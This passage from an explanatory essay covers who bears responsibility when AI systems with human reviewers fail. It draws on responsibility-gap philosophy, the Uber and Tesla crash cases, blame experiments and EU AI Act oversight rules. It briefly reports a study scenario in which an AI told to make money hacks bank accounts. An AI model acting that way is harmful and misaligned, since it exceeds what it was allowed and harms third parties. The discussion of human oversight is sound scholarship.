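The reviewer's degree of responsibility is the same however little time they had. But if they would have blocked the answer given two minutes to review it, the time limit was decisive and also has a degree of responsibility of 1. The investigator will find this only if the model includes the time limit.

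The average share of influence would reflect the reviewer's hurry indirectly. A reviewer who had time to override only 1 percent of verdicts, equally in both directions, would have a share of 0.08. From that, the employer could tell that the review was having little effect, but not whether the reviewer or the time limit was the reason.

On Douer and Meyer's measure of reasonableness, approving was the best choice at 5 percent, with an expected harm of 0.5 units against 0.95 for blocking. At 30 percent, approving had an expected harm of 3 units against 0.7 for blocking, and its reasonableness fell to 0.10. Even this figure depends on the units, because the formula uses exponentials. If the investigator assigned twice as many units to every harm, the reasonableness would be 0.01.

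Under Qi and colleagues' framework, an employer could shift responsibility to reviewers by giving them less time, if the imaginary human working alone is given the same time limit. With only ten seconds, that human would probably miss the problem too, so the error would count as inevitable and the reviewer would be responsible. If that human had two minutes and caught the problem, the error would count as avoidable, and the AI and the designer would be responsible instead.

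Other accounts are based on what a person could have done. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts people as responsible if they could have guaranteed that the outcome was prevented, whatever anyone else did. The hurried reviewer could have done this by blocking every answer, but a reviewer who did that would be useless.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses probabilities to assign responsibility. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, one would have had a 0.8 chance of stopping and the other a 0.4 chance. Even if both had braked, there was a 0.12 chance of a crash, which leaves 0.88 of the responsibility to assign to the cars. Dividing this by Shapley values gives 0.64 to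 the car more likely to stop and 0.24 to the other.

This approach works for a reviewer if the investigator doesn't count blocking every answer as an option. Suppose one reviewer has ten seconds per answer, enough to catch 20 percent of unsafe answers with a careful look, and another has two minutes, enough to catch 70 percent. If each approves an unsafe answer without looking, the first has given up a 20 percent chance of stopping it and the second a 70 percent chance. The hurried reviewer is less responsible because they could have done less.

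### What someone should have done

These examples support the general objection that the formulas seem to measure causes, but each needs a norm, meaning a standard for what somebody should have done. The investigator has to decide what the reviewer should have known, how long a review should take, and whether blocking everything is an acceptable alternative. Even the decision to include the time limit in the model can depend on whether the investigator thinks the employer should have set a different one.

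Ordinary judgements of causation depend on norms too. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) analyses a story by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a department lets its administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist's desk but forbids professors from taking them. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist later has none left. Both actions were decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, but people tend to say that the professor caused the problem. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) allows for this by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. A situation in which the professor obeys the rule is more normal than one in which the assistant doesn't take a pen, so the professor's action counts as more of a cause.

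"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, so *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) treats norms separately from probabilities. If all the reviewers on a team approve answers without reading them, doing so is normal in the first sense but still breaks the rules.

People also apply different standards to humans and machines. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. In another experiment, the user ordered the hacking, and the ratings were 62 for the AI and 82 for the user, although participants thought the theft would have been about as unlikely without the AI as without the user.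 When the researchers swapped the roles, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI even when both had done the same thing.

The objection is slightly too broad, because an employer can calculate the human's actual share of influence from a log of verdicts without deciding what anybody should have done. For the same reason, the share doesn't show whether a reviewer corrects errors or introduces them. The other formulas do need norms, but they are still useful if investigators state which norms they used. Two investigators might agree that the reviewer approved the answer, that blocking it would have prevented the harm, and that ten seconds was too short to read it. If one puts the degree of blame at 0.05 and the other at 0.30, they can see that they disagree about whether to hold the reviewer to a standard the reviewer had no time to meet.

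## Who is answerable for a failure

One person may have to explain a failure while another deserves the blame and a third has to pay. When a reviewer with ten seconds per case approves a chatbot's dangerous answer, a court may make the employer pay, and only the manager who set the time limit can explain the failure. Blame is harder to assign, and some philosophers think nobody deserves it for certain failures involving AI.

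### The case for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines. The operator answers for what a machine does as long as it behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for it when it doesn't. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars with a 20-minute radio delay and it drives into a hole during a sandstorm, society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

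A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that steers itself and records which kinds of ground were easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer could not have known what it would learn on Mars. In another of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Some of these systems learn by trial and error, so their mistakes are part of how they work and don't show that the manufacturer was careless.

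In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He considers blaming the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself when such a weapon commits a war crime, and rejects all three. He concludes that using these weapons would be unjust, because fighting justly requires that somebody can answer for the deaths. Matthias, by contrast, thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic.

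The argument they share has three premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. With some AI systems, no person has enough control or foresight.
3. A machine cannot deserve blame.

It follows that nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that these systems do. This is the responsibility gap.

Matthias was writing about machines that learn while in use, but the model behind a chatbot usually stays the same between updates. Its developers still can't predict all its answers. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) notes that more recent writers trace the responsibility gap mainly to the opacity, complexity and unpredictability of AI systems in general.

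A human reviewer may not close the gap. Matthias considered adding one to a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He dismissed the idea in a footnote, arguing that nobody would need the program if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. Employers now often use both a program and a reviewer, because checking an answer can take less time than producing one. But a reviewer who has too little time to check properly may have little more control over the outcome than a pathologist who isn't there.

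### Replies to the argument

The first premise is too strict if it means that a person must foresee the particular harm. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child deserves blame, even though the driver could not have known which child it would be. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift without warning buyers of its dangers, but treats this as a separate point. It is central for an employer who has run a joint test, because the employer then knows roughly how many of the AI's errors will get past the reviewer. An employer who carries on with that much foresight deserves blame, unless every alternative is worse. The premise is more plausible for a kind of failure that no reasonable test would have revealed.

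Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) replies to the second premise. Nyholm accepts that automated cars and weapons act in a limited sense, but argues that they act as junior partners of people who set their goals, supervise them and can stop them. Those people therefore share the responsibility. The driver of a partly automated car has some of it, and a company that monitors its cars and updates their software may too. This reply is convincing when somebody is actually supervising. The reviewer with ten seconds per case can do little supervising, so on Nyholm's reasoning more of the responsibility should lie with whoever set the time limit.

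In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that any gap exists. He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible set of practices and that some of them can extend to machines, which challenges the third premise. People can demand an account of how a system reached its output, and can correct or restrict it afterwards. But an injured user may also want an apology or compensation, and retraining a model provides neither. Tigard's reply narrows the gap, but a person or a company still has to provide some of what people want from blame.

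In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener grants the argument for a responsibility gap for the sake of discussion and asks whether people can close the gap by choice. He argues that a person can become answerable for an AI's harm by declaring that they are, much as a person can give permission by consenting. The declaration can come before or after the harm. It commits the person to answering to the victims, but doesn't make them liable to blame or punishment. A hospital director could do this for a diagnostic system that nobody fully understands. But directors who expect harm can decline to make the declaration, or can press a junior doctor to make it instead, so a voluntary arrangement may be least effective for the riskiest systems.

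*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Insurance and taxes already pay for many accidents that are nobody's fault. They can compensate victims of AI too, but a company that never bears the cost has less reason to prevent accidents. Matthias later stressed the power of companies, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

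### When everybody has an excuse

A responsibility gap can arise even without a machine that learns. When many people contribute to a harm, each may have done or known too little to deserve blame for it. Philosophers and political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an automated car whose behaviour depends on its driver, its manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers and three public agencies. AI makes the problem worse by involving more people and making it harder to predict how their work will interact.

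At Kenwood High School, the monitoring staff, the principal and the police officers could each offer an excuse. Some of these excuses may be good, but "I only did my part" is a poor excuse for whoever divided up the work. However, a vendor and a customer may each design half of a process, with neither responsible for checking that the halves fit together.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of gap, because people want several things from those responsible for a system.

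| What people want | How AI can leave a gap |
|---|---|
| Someone to blame for wrongdoing | Nobody involved in an avoidable car crash could have predicted or prevented it alone |
| An explanation from the person who acted | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
| An explanation from a public body | A government bases decisions on a private company's system, which the public can't easily examine |
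| People who try to prevent harm in the first place | Engineers or managers think only about a system's technical benefits |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. An insurer may compensate a patient even though nobody can explain the diagnosis, and the owner of a perfectly explainable system may ignore its explanations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject both the view that the responsibility gap cannot be closed and the view that it does not exist. They also doubt that a new technical tool or liability rule alone could close all four gaps.

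A law can make a company answerable for something it lacks the information to control. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring software built on another company's language model. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that builds the hiring software is responsible for its compliance, but may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer. The hiring software company's customers then struggle to oversee the software, even though a human recruiter still makes the final decision.

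### What would count as human control

The remedy that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour is "meaningful human control", a term they share with the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018):

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
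- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An airbag meets both without anyone approving its firing, because it responds to crashes as its designers intended and they know what it can do. A team with a human reviewer can still fail both. If the employer has answers checked to protect users, a team that corrects only 15 percent of the AI's errors tracks that reason badly. Tracing fails if the vendor knows only the AI's weaknesses, the employer knows only how the AI is used, and the reviewer knows neither.

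The employer could improve tracing by giving one manager the results of the joint test and the power to withdraw the system. The manager needs both, because an employer could otherwise satisfy the condition on paper by naming someone who understands the danger but can't do anything about it. Tracking and tracing both come in degrees, and their definitions don't settle how much tracking or understanding is enough.

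### Blaming the nearest human

Unlike Matthias, Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will find someone to blame too easily, and that it will be the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares a human operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, and this protects the system and its makers. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the machinery had shaped what the operators could see and do.

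The two worries are compatible. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, people who badly want to blame somebody may settle on whoever was closest to the failure. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's similar warning about scapegoats.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a good test of both ideas. A test car that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It repeatedly reclassified her, each time discarding its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact,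 but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid needless emergency stops, and had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving.

The investigators found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, seldom checking on its operators and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop monitoring automation that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

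The argument for a responsibility gap fails here at its second premise. Uber could have foreseen that someone would cross the road outside a crossing, and the difficulty of watching a machine that seldom needs help was well known long before Uber existed. The concept of meaningful human control is more informative. The system did not track an obvious reason to brake, because its design made no allowance for such pedestrians. It is also doubtful that the tracing condition was met, because it is hard to identify anyone who both understood how the braking delay would combine with a bored operator and accepted responsibility for the result.

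The aftermath partly fits Elish's account. Uber settled with members of the woman's family within weeks. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but in 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. The operator, the only party to face criminal punishment, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, so she was not a pure case of a moral crumple zone. But her employer had given her a job that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have helped her, and rarely checked how she was doing.

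### How people divide the blame

Elish's evidence consists of case histories, which can't show how most people assign blame. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, report four experiments with 1,801 people recruited online. Participants imagined that a two-member team at a lender had made a mistake with customers' loans, but they weren't told which member was at fault. The team was a human and an AI system for a random half of participants, and two humans for the rest. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers put more of it on a particular human team member, who was either the participant or another employee.

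| Mistake | Human being rated | Partner is an AI | Partner is a human | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Discriminatory lending (first study) | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| Falsified financial information | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Unaffordable loans | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth study) | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
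| Discriminatory lending (fourth study) | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

In every case, people put more responsibility on a human whose partner was an AI. The differences range from 7 to 13 points, or to 14 if a slightly higher average in the paper's summary is correct. The effect was about as large for a filing error that made colleagues work some overtime as for falsified records. It also appeared when people judged themselves, although people usually try to deflect blame.

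Nyilasy and colleagues think the explanation is perceived autonomy, meaning how free each member seems to be to choose what to do. Participants in the second study saw the human as much more autonomous than the AI, which accounted for 5.3 of the average difference of 12.2 points but left more than half of it unexplained. The researchers asked about autonomy only after participants had assigned responsibility, so some people may have adjusted their view of the AI to fit the blame they had already given. The effect was not explained by how much of a mind people thought the AI had or by feeling threatened by it.

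The researchers treat an even split as the neutral answer because participants had no information about who was at fault. This is debatable, since someone who believes that only people can be morally responsible has a principled reason to hold the human fully responsible, even without knowing who made the mistake. The scale also left out the bank's managers and the AI's vendor, so participants had no way to blame them. Participants also disagreed more than the averages show. For the falsified records, ratings of the human were about twice as spread out when the partner was an AI.

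All the participants judged imagined scenarios about loans, and the researchers did not preregister the studies (publish their plans before collecting the data). The effect is consistent across the four experiments, but nobody has shown that managers or juries would behave the same way in real cases.

In an earlier set of experiments, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imagined crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a main driver and a backup driver shared control. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and the experiments varied who had made a mistake. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020) reports that when only one driver had made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine had both made errors, people blamed the machine less.

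People do blame machines in other circumstances. Nyilasy and colleagues cite several studies in which participants readily blamed an AI or an algorithm after something went wrong. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Peng Liu and Yong Du found that people judged an imagined crash more harshly when a car's automation caused it than when its human driver caused an equivalent one. In the experiments by Carro and Lagnado described earlier, people saw an AI that chose to hack bank accounts as more of a cause than the user who had only asked it for money.

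Together, these findings may mean that people are willing to blame a machine that clearly went wrong by itself, but blame the human when both went wrong or when nobody knows which one did. If so, overseers are in a bad position, because oversight normally fails when the AI gives a wrong verdict and the reviewer lets it stand, which means both went wrong. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient towards faulty automation for the same reason, and suggested that national safety rules might be needed.

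### A jury divides the fault

In April 2019 the driver of a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while the car's Autopilot system was on. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing a 22-year-old woman and severely injuring her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026). Autopilot could steer within a lane, keep its distance from other traffic and warn of collisions, but the driver was supposed to supervise it. The injured man and the woman's family settled with the driver and also sued Tesla.

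In August 2025 a federal jury put 67 percent of the fault on the driver and 33 percent on Tesla. CBT News reports that the jury awarded compensation of $19.5 million to the woman's estate and $23.1 million to her boyfriend, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had argued that the car was not defective and that the driver alone was to blame.

The jury's percentages are a judgement about fault, unlike Chockler and Halpern's formal degrees of responsibility, and they don't determine the whole award. More than four fifths of it is punitive, and according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the judge told the jury to base that part on Tesla's knowledge of the danger, the degree of its misconduct and its finances. A company can therefore have the smaller share of the fault and still face a very large penalty for its own conduct.

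A moral crumple zone would have left the driver with all the blame. This driver had real control over the car and deserved a good deal of the blame, but the plaintiffs could also point to how Tesla had encouraged people to think about supervision. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 promotional video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged. After presenting the supervisor as a legal formality, Tesla was in a weak position to insist that the supervisor was in charge.

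The verdict may still be overturned. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in July. The Chamber objects to the punitive award and to any duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla, argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Legislators could also change the rules. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but that its sponsor can reintroduce it.

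### What European law requires of oversight

The Florida jury decided who should pay after a person had failed to supervise a machine. The EU's AI Act tries to make supervision work beforehand. It applies its strictest rules to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing. The text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

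- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer who gave a reviewer ten seconds to check an answer that takes two minutes to read would have trouble arguing that the reviewer had enough support.

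None of this binds anyone yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

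Ben Green argues that requirements like these can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that research suggests people do badly, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, since a human is supposedly checking them, and let agencies and vendors shift blame to that human without improving the decisions.

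The AI Act avoids part of this criticism because Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on companies and other organisations, not on the individual overseer. But organisations can still shift blame to the overseer. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, points out that if the system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions. A company could give a reviewer an override button, a training course and a written warning about automation bias, then cite all three as evidence that the reviewer failed.

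Those measures may also do little to improve decisions. A reviewer who is aware of automation bias still doesn't know which verdicts are wrong, and in Shi and colleagues' study, people who saw an AI's answers corrected far fewer of its errors than people who did not. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate. Even two careful checks can miss the problem. In the North Dakota case, a second officer might well have confirmed that the woman's face matched the fake identity cards without showing that she had used them.

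Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before using it. He writes about governments, but employers could fairly easily adopt the second requirement by testing reviewers and the AI together and measuring how often the reviewers correct its errors. The evidence doesn't support giving up on human oversight, since the fact-checkers who saw an AI's sources without its verdict corrected its errors about as often as people working unaided.
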